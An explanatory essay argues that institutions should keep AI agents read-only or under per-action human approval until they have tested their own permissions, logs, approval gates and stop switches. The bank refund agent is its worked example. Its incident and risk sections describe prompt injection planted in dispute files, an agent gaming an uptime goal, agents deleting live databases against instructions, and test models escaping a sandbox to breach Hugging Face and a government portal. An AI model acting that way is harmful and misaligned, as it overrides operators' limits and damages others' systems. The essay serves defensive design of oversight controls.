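# Keeping AI read-only or under human approval until an institution's controls are verified

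## What the rule says and where it comes from

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it look things up and take actions in other systems. A bank, hospital or government office that installs one has to decide how much it may do on its first day. Under one cautious rule, the agent may only read records, or may act only when a person approves each action, until the institution has tested the permissions, logs and stop mechanisms around the agent and shown that its own staff control them. The institution can then let the agent act without approval, adding one kind of action at a time, and can withdraw that permission later.

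No single standard states this whole rule, so an institution that adopts it cannot claim compliance by citing one document. The rule combines two ideas. The first is staged deployment, which means widening a system's access step by step, and it comes from security engineering. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner cyber agencies, recommends it for agents but does not specify whether the operator or a vendor should hold the controls. The second idea, that the institution must hold them, comes from writing on AI sovereignty. Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues this for armed forces, but its design permanently requires human approval for consequential actions and includes no step that gives the AI more autonomy.

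### A refund agent

A retail bank might buy an AI agent to help with disputed card payments, such as when a customer reports that a shop charged twice or that a parcel never came. The agent reads the dispute file, which holds the complaint, the card transaction, the merchant's reply and any earlier letters. It then prepares a refund with an amount, an account and a short reason. It prepares 400 refunds a day, or one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour shift.

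The agent's work involves four systems. It reads the card ledger and the dispute files in the case system. Refunds go out through the payment system, and customers are told about them through the messaging system. The bank can lose money through the payment system and misinform customers through the messaging system, so those are the two connections worth debating.

A vendor supplies and hosts the model. The bank's head of dispute operations answers for every refund, whether a person or the model prepared it, and a team of dispute officers does the checking. The board oversees them. *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for US bank examiners, allows directors to delegate the design and testing of controls to staff or outside parties, but not to delegate responsibility for those controls to either. On that view, a contract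 with the model's vendor does not transfer any of the directors' responsibility to the vendor.

### The parts between the agent and the money

A language model produces text, and it acts on other systems through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For example, a refund request names the refund tool and gives a case number, an amount and an account. Ordinary software receives the request and either carries it out or refuses. This makes it possible to control what the model does, because the software can apply rules that the model cannot rewrite.

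The control layer fills the gap with the identities, permissions, policy checks, approvals, logs and stop mechanisms that stand between an agent and an institution's systems. At the bank it would include the agent's login, the list of systems that login can access, a limit on refund size, the officers' approval screen and a switch that cuts the agent off. It would also include an audit record of what the agent proposed, what people decided and what then happened, kept where the agent cannot alter it.

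In read-only operation, the agent can retrieve information but holds no credential that can change a record or send anything out. Instructions alone don't make an agent read-only. If a bank tells its agent not to issue refunds but the agent's login still opens the payment system, the agent has full access.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that an AI system has available, and a permission is an authorisation to use it. The bank's connection to the payment system is an affordance, and a 50-dollar ceiling on refunds is a permission. They advise asking whether the task needs the affordance at all before narrowing it with permissions. Leaving out the payment connection is the surest way to keep the agent read-only.

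An approval gate is a point where the control layer holds a proposed action until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. The gate enforces a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which no action takes effect without a person's decision. People also use "human-in-the-loop" loosely to describe monitoring, such as when a supervisor watches refunds go out and can halt them. Monitoring is valuable, but the supervisor is not in the loop, because refunds go through even if they do nothing.

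### Three states

| State | What the refund agent can do | How the refund goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Retrieve dispute files and show a draft refund on an officer's screen | The officer enters it by hand |
| Act with approval | Submit a refund to the approval gate | The control layer pays it once an officer accepts |
| Act within limits | Issue refunds of a permitted kind, up to a fixed size and number | The control layer pays it at once and logs it; staff check samples later |

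Moving an agent from read-only operation to acting with approval is a significant change, even though an officer decides in both cases, because it gives the agent a path to the payment system. While the agent is read-only, a bad draft does no harm until a person copies it out. Once the agent can act, only the approval gate blocks that path. If a proposal can bypass the gate, or if the agent can change the amount after the officer has accepted it, the officer's careful review gives no protection. Before moving an agent out of read-only operation, the bank should therefore have evidence that the gate holds every action until an officer approves it, that the bank pays exactly what the officer accepted, and that the agent cannot edit the audit log.

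Before the agent can act within limits, the institution needs that evidence and a record of how good the agent's proposals are. The institution then makes a release decision, a recorded decision to let the agent perform an action class without approval of each action. An action class is a group of actions of similar impact and reversibility that the institution permits or withholds together, such as refunds under 50 dollars. Elapsed time alone is poor evidence, because six months without incident at the gate show little if nobody tried to bypass it.

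Because release is decided separately for each action class, one agent can be in several states at once. The refund agent might pay a 20-dollar refund on its own, wait for an officer to approve a 900-dollar one, and be unable to write to the customer about either. An agent can also be demoted to approval or read-only operation after a failure or a material change, such as a new model version from the vendor. The bank doesn't have to release an action class that passes the tests, and it may decide to require approval for large refunds permanently.

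### Older roots

Most of the ideas behind this rule are half a century old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege, the principle that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone suspects misuse. They also advised designers to start with no access and justify each grant. People soon notice a mistaken refusal because it stops their work, but a mistaken grant can go unnoticed for years.

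Their glossary contains early versions of the rule's other parts. A permission can allow reading without writing. Certifying a protection mechanism means checking that it is accurate, correct and complete. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which lets a person judge whether the access is necessary. The word is rare now, but an approval gate is very nearly a prescript applied to a program.

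The practice of requiring a second person's approval comes from finance. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. Joint custody makes two people equally accountable for a physical thing, such as a vault that opens only with two keys held by different people. Dual control means that one person verifies or approves another's work. The FDIC applied dual control to computers too. Some transactions, such as changes to a bank's master files, should need codes or terminal keys from two people, and someone uninvolved should review the exception reports that follow supervisory approvals. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* requires the same kind of checks, including double signatures, under the name "four-eyes" principle.

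An approval gate is a form of dual control in which a program replaces one of the two people, but the fit is imperfect. The FDIC argues that when two people are involved, each person's work verifies the other's, and fraud is much less likely because it takes more than one person. This reasoning depends on both people being able to lose their jobs. Because an AI agent has no job to lose, accountability falls entirely on the officer who approves its proposals and the managers above. The officer also receives 400 proposals a day, more than most human colleagues could produce.

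The rule for AI agents takes its limits from least privilege and dual control, and lifts them once the institution has working controls of its own. Neither tradition includes such a condition. Least privilege grants whatever access a task needs, so on its own it would give a refund agent access to the payment system on the first day. Dual control stays in place indefinitely, and banks still require the second vault key after a year in which nothing has gone missing.

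### Two meanings of sovereignty

That second requirement introduces the term "sovereignty", which causes a good deal of confusion. Much of the writing on AI sovereignty is about countries. It covers whose law governs the data, where the servers are, and which foreign companies a government depends on. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) sets out the usual varieties. Data sovereignty is about jurisdiction over personal and government data, cloud sovereignty about hosting location and access control, and digital sovereignty about broader national control of information systems. An institution can have the same concerns. The bank may want its dispute files to stay in the country, and may prefer a supplier that no foreign government can order to stop serving it.

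The other meaning is operational authority over what the AI may do. This includes who decides that a refund above 50 dollars needs an officer's approval, and who can stop the agent without calling the vendor. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions about it, and act on them. The paper is about data centres and optical networks, so its distinction applies to agent permissions only by analogy.

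Wei and Shu come closer with "decision sovereignty", which they define as authoritative control over which outputs may inform which actions, how the system routes tasks, which model version runs, what constraints apply, what the logs record and who gives final approval. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't rest on an experiment.

The bank could have legal control without operational authority. Suppose every dispute file is stored in a national data centre under national law, but the vendor's engineers can raise the approval threshold in the vendor's web console. An officer still clicks "accept" on large refunds, but the vendor decides what counts as large. Wei and Shu warn that a person can remain nominally in the loop while an outside supplier sets the options and the boundaries. The reverse is possible too. The model might run abroad, on hardware the bank will never see, while the bank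 holds the payment credentials, the gate and the log. The vendor could then cause disruption by withdrawing the service, but it could not send out a refund.

Sources disagree about how much of that dependence an institution can accept. *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, an essay by an independent researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves the term "genuine control" for institutions with authority over the hardware, the data and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). An institution that rents a model through a vendor's interface falls into the lowest of the essay's three tiers, wherever its data is stored. Wei and Shu accept outside models as long as the institution can replace them and keeps control of routing, constraints, logs and approval.

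Their standard is more usable for deciding when an agent may act, because under the essay's standard, a bank that rents its model could never release an agent, however well its gates worked. But the essay is right about the danger that vendors often reserve the right to update a model unilaterally, so a bank that cannot hold a version fixed may have tested a model that has since changed.

A formal right can also be unusable in practice. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 references, Tran (2026) observes that a state can keep legal jurisdiction over a service and still have no practical way to change provider. Leaving may mean rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, and retraining staff. A bank whose contract lets it leave at thirty days' notice is in the same position if the move would take a year.

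Sellers have an interest in leaving the two meanings blurred. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and finds that they often change how customers depend on those companies without ending the dependence. One Microsoft offering lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time, which protects dispute files well but doesn't determine whether an agent may pay a refund.

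"Sovereignty criteria" has no agreed definition. In *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Juan Pava and three Stanford colleagues call AI sovereignty "systematically underspecified". They write that governments usually mean national agency, while companies often mean running AI on their own premises, avoiding dependence on vendors and keeping control of data and models. Even the companies' meaning is mostly about hosting and supply.

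Official lists of sovereignty criteria include the 48 in the European Commission's *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026) and the harmonised criteria in a proposed EU regulation, which Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* describes. Both concern cloud services. A rule about releasing agents needs a narrower definition, in which sovereignty criteria test whether the institution itself, and not a vendor or the agent, can decide, enforce, inspect, stop and replace what the AI does.

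## Why authority is withheld until the controls are tested

A bank gets less use from its refund agent if it keeps the agent read-only or requires an officer to approve its actions. This is worth accepting because, until someone has tested the controls on the agent, the bank doesn't know how much it could lose. The agent will sometimes make a mistake or follow an instruction from someone who wants to misuse it. The harm then depends on how well the controls limit what the agent can access, and on whether they let someone notice the mistake, stop the agent and undo what it did.

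### From one bad refund to an unknown loss

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point out that language models quite often get facts wrong, and that an AI agent may take different actions on identical prompts. An agent that handles one refund correctly may therefore mishandle an identical one. An agent can also meet its target in a way nobody wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid reboots. If the bank scored its refund agent on how fast it closed disputes, the agent might approve nearly all of them, since customers who get their money back rarely reopen a case.

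Outsiders can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it follows the text as an instruction. Dispute files are vulnerable because customers and merchants write much of what is in them. A customer could write in a complaint that the bank has already approved a larger refund, and the agent might treat this as the bank's own statement.

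If 2% of the agent's 400 daily refunds are wrong, officers have eight bad drafts to correct each day while the agent is read-only. If the agent can pay refunds itself, those mistakes cost money, but a working control layer limits the loss. With a ceiling of 50 dollars per refund and a limit of 400 refunds a day, the agent can pay out at most 20,000 dollars a day, even if an attacker controls every refund. If staff notice by the evening and recover half the money, the loss is 10,000 dollars. The bank's managers can decide in advance whether they would accept that loss.

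But the 10,000-dollar estimate holds only if the controls work. The ceiling might apply on the officers' screen but not to requests that reach the payment system by another route. The daily count might reset whenever the software restarts. The stop switch might block new refunds while hundreds already in the queue still go out. The log might record what the agent requested rather than what the payment system paid, in which case nobody would notice the problem by the evening. Any one of these faults would make the estimate wrong, and the bank has no better one.

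Testing the agent more thoroughly doesn't solve this. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and that many existing evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. A thousand correct refunds on ordinary disputes are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a file containing a planted instruction. A refund ceiling is much easier to check because it is ordinary software. If the ceiling is 50 dollars, a tester can submit a 51-dollar refund by every available route and see whether any goes through.

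A very accurate agent whose limits don't work can lose more in an hour than a mediocre one whose limits do. The argument for withholding authority therefore doesn't assume that the agent is malicious, or even that it is less accurate than a person.

### The guidance from six security agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives this reasoning official backing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released it on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories.

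| Risk category | What the agencies describe | How it could arise at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity | The agent's login opens every customer account, including those with no dispute |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted add-ons, poor separation between systems, or permissions that software checks only at start-up | The bank lowers the refund ceiling at noon and the agent keeps working to the morning's ceiling |
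| Behaviour | Misread instructions, unwanted shortcuts, deception, or manipulation by outsiders | The agent follows a line that a merchant planted in a reply |
| Structural | Faults that spread between connected agents and tools | A second agent writes to customers on the strength of the refund agent's wrong decision |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions and scattered logs make it hard to trace a cause | Nobody can tell whether the model, a tool or an officer set the amount |

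Only the behaviour category is mainly about the model. Risks in the other categories come largely from the access people give an agent and the systems they connect it to, so a better model would leave much of the risk in place.

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a procurement agent that manages an organisation's purchase approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can do everything the agent can, including change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because each action carries the identity of a trusted agent.

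Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with little access uses a program with a lot of access to do what they could not do themselves. The organisation in the procurement case did have logs, but they made the attacker's payments look normal, which delayed detection. In another of the agencies' scenarios, closer to the refund agent, an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on in a customer support system and moves from there to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how a loss could happen but not how often losses occur.

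The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out the refund agent even if it were read-only, because dispute files hold customers' personal and financial details. But the same document recommends human approval before an agent takes high-impact actions such as deleting critical records, which would be pointless if agents were never used for such actions. The agencies' conclusion suggests that low-risk work is where an institution starts, since it recommends deploying agents incrementally and "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all, because simplifying or dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

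For phased deployment, the guidance advises operators to roll back an agent's access and independence after failures. It also advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. It sets no date or test for when they have matured, so an institution that follows the guidance has to set its own.

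### Four incidents and the controls that were missing

A week before the guidance came out, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database and its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete stored data, which turned out to belong to the live system. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours.

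Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that PocketOS had instructed its agent not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. But PocketOS had no means of enforcing the rule. The agent was doing test work, yet it could reach a key to live data. Railway, the cloud provider, carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it, and the backups were stored close enough to the database to be deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds, so a supervisor watching the screen could hardly have reacted in time. Most of this account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. Railway says that it keeps separate disaster backups and has restored the data, which was possible because at least one copy was beyond the agent's reach.

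A similar failure had made news nine months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, but the agent could still change the database.

In the largest of these incidents, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The models obtained some private data and a large number of credentials. OpenAI later found that the incident had affected more outside organisations than it initially reported, according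 to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team.

OpenAI was using the missing controls elsewhere. It reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied the safeguards on its public products to these tests, or switched on the monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring. Even so, the gap in visibility was large. An internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Hugging Face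 disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

This hurt OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training of new models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August, which the company describes as a significant cost. It has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

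In this incident, OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the models got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Passing a test may not reveal faults that the testers didn't think to look for. An institution therefore needs ways to notice and stop an agent even when the barrier around it fails.

In June 2026, another internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June, based on documents tabled in parliament, though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese first dated it to 18 July.

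The direct harm was small. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government said the agent accessed no personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

Ministers were more alarmed by how long everyone took to find out. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. It told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the message about 36 hours later. So for most of the summer, neither the agent's operator nor the portal's owner could have stopped or undone anything, because neither knew about the breach.

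The Medicare case also shows that giving an agent a task that involves only reading doesn't make the agent read-only. The model was researching medical spending, but according to OpenAI's notice to the agency, it created a small test file on the government's server, which a read-only agent could not have done.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, finds that the incident matters less for its immediate effects than for the gaps it exposed in the country's preparedness. It adds that nobody, including the companies developing the technology, yet knows the full extent of such risks. The government now plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026).

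Four incidents cannot show how often agents fail, because agents that work without trouble rarely make the news. The two OpenAI cases also match the bank's situation imperfectly, because the organisations that were breached had not deployed the agents, and approval gates on their own AI would not have protected them. The bank can still learn from those cases how an operator loses track of its agents, since it would operate the refund agent. The PocketOS and Replit cases are closer to the bank's situation and directly support the third step of the argument. PocketOS did not know how much it could lose from an agent working in a test environment until the agent had deleted the live database.

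### The case against waiting

Withholding authority also has drawbacks, and a critic of the rule can argue that institutions underrate them. Most of an agent's value comes from finishing the job. If an officer needs three minutes to check each of the agent's drafts and enter the refund, 400 refunds a day take 20 hours of staff time, the work of two and a half full-time officers. If the agent paid the refunds itself and staff checked one in twenty, the checking would take one hour. The read-only agent still saves the work of reading files and drafting, but each day the bank waits to grant authority, its staff spend 19 more hours on refunds than they would if the agent paid them.

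Elsewhere the delay can cause harm. If an agent detects a stolen card at three in the morning and can only leave a note for the day shift, the thief may empty the account before anyone acts. If a hospital agent spots a dangerous test result and has to queue it for approval, the patient may be treated hours too late. The OpenAI incidents support this point, since a person who had to approve each defensive step would be too slow. PM&C's reviewers want greater use of AI in cyber defence, and OpenAI wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do, with the eventual aim of fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

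Institutions may also misjudge when to grant authority because the mistakes an agent makes are easier to see than the losses it would have prevented. If an agent pays the wrong person, there is a record and someone has to answer for it, but a fraud that an unrestricted agent would have stopped looks like any other fraud. A manager whose career depends on avoiding visible mistakes will withhold authority longer than the bank's customers would want. The manager may also hold the agent to a standard that staff don't meet, since dispute officers make wrong payments and fall for false stories too.

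Strict rules can increase the use of uncontrolled AI. Dispute officers who have a long queue and an official tool that does only part of the job may paste case files into a consumer chatbot or connect a personal agent to their own logins. Such an agent could act in the bank's payment system with the officer's full access and without the bank's limits on AI, and the bank's log would attribute its actions to the officer.

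Finally, an institution may end up withholding authority indefinitely. The environment that OpenAI's models escaped from had passed its tests, so a nervous committee can always argue that passing is not proof and ask for more tests. The six agencies' advice to hold back until standards mature has the same weakness.

These arguments are plausible, but reporting on the incidents includes few measurements of the costs they describe. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), which is mainly about banks restricting their own agents, cites one unnamed source who saw a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. The source gives no figures for missed fraud or lost hours. A bank could estimate its own costs by recording how long each of the agent's correct proposals waited and what happened in the meantime.

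### Limits by action class and a date for the decision

The best reply to the critic is to accept much of this and narrow the rule. Since the bank releases each action class separately, it can weigh the drawbacks of waiting for each one. The agencies recommend something similar when they ask operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

A rough calculation shows how the value of an approval gate depends on the size of the refund. Let p be the chance that a proposed refund is wrong, c the chance that an officer catches the mistake, L the loss if it goes through, and D the cost of review and delay. On average, the gate is worth having when p × c × L is greater than D. Suppose that p is 2%, c is 80%, and D is 2 dollars, which is three minutes of an officer's time at 40 dollars an hour. The gate then breaks even on a 125-dollar refund. For a 20-dollar refund, it prevents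 an average loss of only 32 cents, so the bank would do better without it. For a 900-dollar refund, it prevents an average loss of 14.40 dollars and is well worth keeping.

That result assumes that L is known. A mistaken 20-dollar refund costs 20 dollars only if the ceiling works and the agent cannot pay the same refund a thousand times. If nobody has tested this, L could be almost any amount, and the calculation doesn't support removing the gate. The critic is right that requiring approval for small refunds wastes money, but the bank can act on that only after testing the controls that keep them small.

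The same reasoning favours letting an agent take some protective actions early. Freezing a card for an hour is easy to reverse, and delaying the freeze may cost the customer everything in the account. A mistaken freeze still does harm, for example to a traveller trying to pay for a hotel, so the bank would limit how many cards the agent could freeze and for how long. A hospital might let an agent page a doctor at once while withholding the power to change a prescription. There is also a strong case for letting an agent stop another agent early, provided staff have a backup way to do the work.

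A plan with dates addresses the worry that authority will be withheld indefinitely. The bank could commit to testing the refund ceiling, the log and the stop switch by the end of March, and to deciding by the middle of April whether the AI may issue refunds under 50 dollars on its own. The plan would name who runs the tests and who makes the decision. If a test fails, the person who decides records the fault and sets a new date. The plan should set deadlines for the tests and the decision but not for granting authority, because a deadline for granting it would put pressure on the staff running the tests to pass a control that doesn't work.

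A halt can be lifted in stages. In August, after the July incident, OpenAI was already resuming some research workloads under new controls while others remained paused pending upgrades.

Neither reply fully answers the point about unapproved tools. An officer who gets a usable draft from a read-only agent has less reason to paste the file into a chatbot, and a published date gives staff a reason to be patient, but some will go around the rule anyway. The bank has to look for unapproved use, and should count it as a drawback each time it considers postponing the decision.

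## Setting the criteria the control layer must pass

Before the bank tests its controls, it has to write down what would count as a pass. If it waits until the results are in, managers who want the refund agent released will be tempted to call any result a pass.

The eight criteria below combine several sources. Most rest on the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies. The agencies say little about leaving a vendor or about foreign law, so the criteria on exit and jurisdiction draw on the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which the Commission wrote to judge bids for cloud contracts. On what counts as evidence, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes that anyone making a claim about an agent should first name the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes those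 records.

The table also assumes, following Wei and Shu, that the bank's own staff hold each control.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence that would satisfy it | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Can the bank tell this agent's actions from everyone else's? | A login and keys that only the refund agent uses, on a register that the bank checks against the agents actually running | Australian Signals Directorate |
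| Permissions | Can the agent do only what its current task needs? | A list of every system and operation the login can reach, with a reason and an expiry time for each | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Enforcement outside the model | Does software that the model cannot change rule on each request? | A 51-dollar refund that fails on every route when the limit is 50 | Australian Signals Directorate |
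| Authority over approvals | Do bank staff decide which actions need a person, and does each approval cover exactly what goes out? | A list of who can change the threshold, with no vendor account on it, and approvals that name the amount and the payee | Australian Signals Directorate; Zhao |
| Audit records | Could the bank find out what happened if the agent's own account were wrong? | Payment records that match the approval log in both directions, in storage the agent cannot write to | Australian Signals Directorate; Zhao |
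| Revocation and stopping | Can bank staff stop the agent, including its queued work, without calling the vendor? | A timed drill on the live system, with a record of what still went out | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Exit and continuity | Who handles the disputes if the vendor or the model disappears? | A rehearsed fallback, with the staff hours it needs | European Commission |
| Location and jurisdiction | Which governments can obtain the data or order the service to stop? | A list of the countries and laws that apply to every supplier in the chain | European Commission |

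### Identity, permissions and enforcement

The agencies want developers to give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. If the refund agent used an officer's login, the log would not show which of them had acted, and the bank could not revoke the agent's access without locking out the officer. The agencies also recommend that the institution keep a register of approved agents and periodically compare it with the agents actually running. That comparison would catch a test copy of the refund agent that someone had launched and forgotten.

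Appendix A of the guidance lists security measures an organisation should have before it introduces agents. Several concern permissions. The organisation should limit access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", replace long-lived keys with credentials that expire when the job ends, and withdraw extra rights as soon as the subtask that needed them is over. The refund agent would then get a key that opens one dispute file for ten minutes, instead of a key that opens the whole case system all year. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data could not have used an expired key.

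The appendix also calls for checks that messages between systems are intact and fresh. At the bank, these checks would reject a refund request that someone had altered in transit, or yesterday's request sent a second time. Under the appendix, organisations should also use only components that the owner "fully understands". Nobody fully understands a large language model, so a bank can apply this requirement to the tools and connections around the model but not to the model itself.

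Appendix A is inadequate as a checklist for release, because a bank could satisfy every line of it and still let its agent pay refunds without anyone checking them. The appendix covers design, development and regularly tested incident response plans, but not human approval, protected logs, jurisdiction or changing vendor. The agencies cover approval and logs elsewhere in the guidance.

For enforcement, the agencies recommend a central policy decision point, which is software that checks each request when the agent makes it. When the refund agent asks to pay 45 dollars, the decision point looks up the agent's identity, the kind of action, the amount and the day's running total, then allows the request, holds it for an officer or refuses it. Keeping every rule in one place makes the limits easier to change and test, but an outage there affects every request, so the payment system has to refuse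 refunds whenever the decision point doesn't respond.

The agencies also suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. It might catch problems that fixed rules miss, such as a refund whose stated reason contradicts the file. But the second agent would normally be a language model too, and text planted in a dispute file could make both fail, so it doesn't meet the enforcement criterion on its own.

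### Approvals, records and stopping

The agencies advise that "system designers or operators", not the AI system, should decide when an action needs a person's approval. The designer is often the vendor, so this advice would let a vendor set the threshold. The bank needs a stricter rule that allows only named members of its staff to change the threshold.

An approval also has to cover the exact action that follows. Zhao gives the constructed example of a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a grant for each external email with an attachment. A person must approve this grant in advance, and it names the recipient and the file. The agent sends a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in the agent's own chat window. The mail gateway records the delivery, but the server that issues grants has no grant for it. Zhao concludes that this one email disproves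 the firm's claim to have followed its policy, provided the server's records are complete.

By the same reasoning, an officer who types "go ahead" in the refund agent's chat window has not approved a refund. The approval should specify the amount and the account, and be recorded in a system that the agent doesn't run. Even then, as Zhao notes, the record cannot show what the approver understood.

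For audit records, the agencies advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. Zhao distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. If a log is signed and each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, the bank can detect an altered entry at once, but not a refund that nobody logged. To find a missing refund, the bank has to compare the log with a record that every refund must pass through and that the agent doesn't write, such as the payment system's ledger. If the ledger shows 400 refunds and the approval log shows 397, three refunds bypassed the approval gate.

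Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. If the bank loses an hour of approval records in a storage failure and finds no violation in the rest, its claim that officers approved every large refund in March is undecidable. For a release decision, the bank should treat this as a fail, because it is withholding authority until it has evidence, and it has none for that hour.

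Staff who switch the agent off on screen also have to revoke its credentials, halt the refunds already in the queue and make sure nothing restarts it. The agencies recommend controls that let people interrupt a task, rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to restore an earlier working version. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if the switch fails. If the refund agent's key lasts ten minutes and the bank refuses to renew it, the agent loses access within ten minutes. At its usual pace, it would pay about eight more refunds in that time, or at most 400 dollars if each refund is capped at 50 dollars.

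### Exit, continuity and jurisdiction

The Commission's framework measures how far a cloud service depends on companies and governments outside the EU. The Commission gives a provider a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) for each of eight objectives. SEAL-0 means non-EU parties have exclusive control. At SEAL-2, EU law applies and is enforceable, but the service still depends materially on non-EU suppliers. SEAL-4 means the EU has complete control, with no critical dependency outside it. The Commission also calculates a weighted score for each bid.

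| Objective | Weight | Example of what the Commission assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Whether the service could continue if someone told the provider to suspend it |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Whether non-EU authorities could compel access to data |
| Data and AI | 10% | Whether the customer alone controls the encryption keys |
| Operational | 15% | How easily a customer could move to another provider |
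| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware and software come from |
| Technology | 15% | Use of open standards and open licences |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Whether the customer or an EU authority can oversee the logs directly |
| Environmental | 5% | Energy use and dependence on scarce materials |

A bank can use several of these questions for its exit criterion, especially those about moving to another provider and surviving a suspension. It should add a time limit. Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* (June 2026), a SEAL-2 service that loses access to its underlying technology keeps running but gets no more updates or security patches. That might be tolerable for a few weeks, but the risk grows with each unpatched flaw.

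Questions about jurisdiction should cover every layer of a service. The Commission asked 43 questions in its tender, 19 of them separately for each technical layer, because a European bidder may build on someone else's technology. The bank's vendor may likewise rent its model from a second company and its computers from a third, each under a different country's law.

The framework can't replace the other criteria. It assesses whether the EU has control, so a wholly European provider can reach the top level and still be an outside company to the bank. None of its objectives concerns who sets an agent's approval threshold or who can stop the agent. A bank could run its refund agent on a SEAL-4 cloud and still be unable to switch the agent off.

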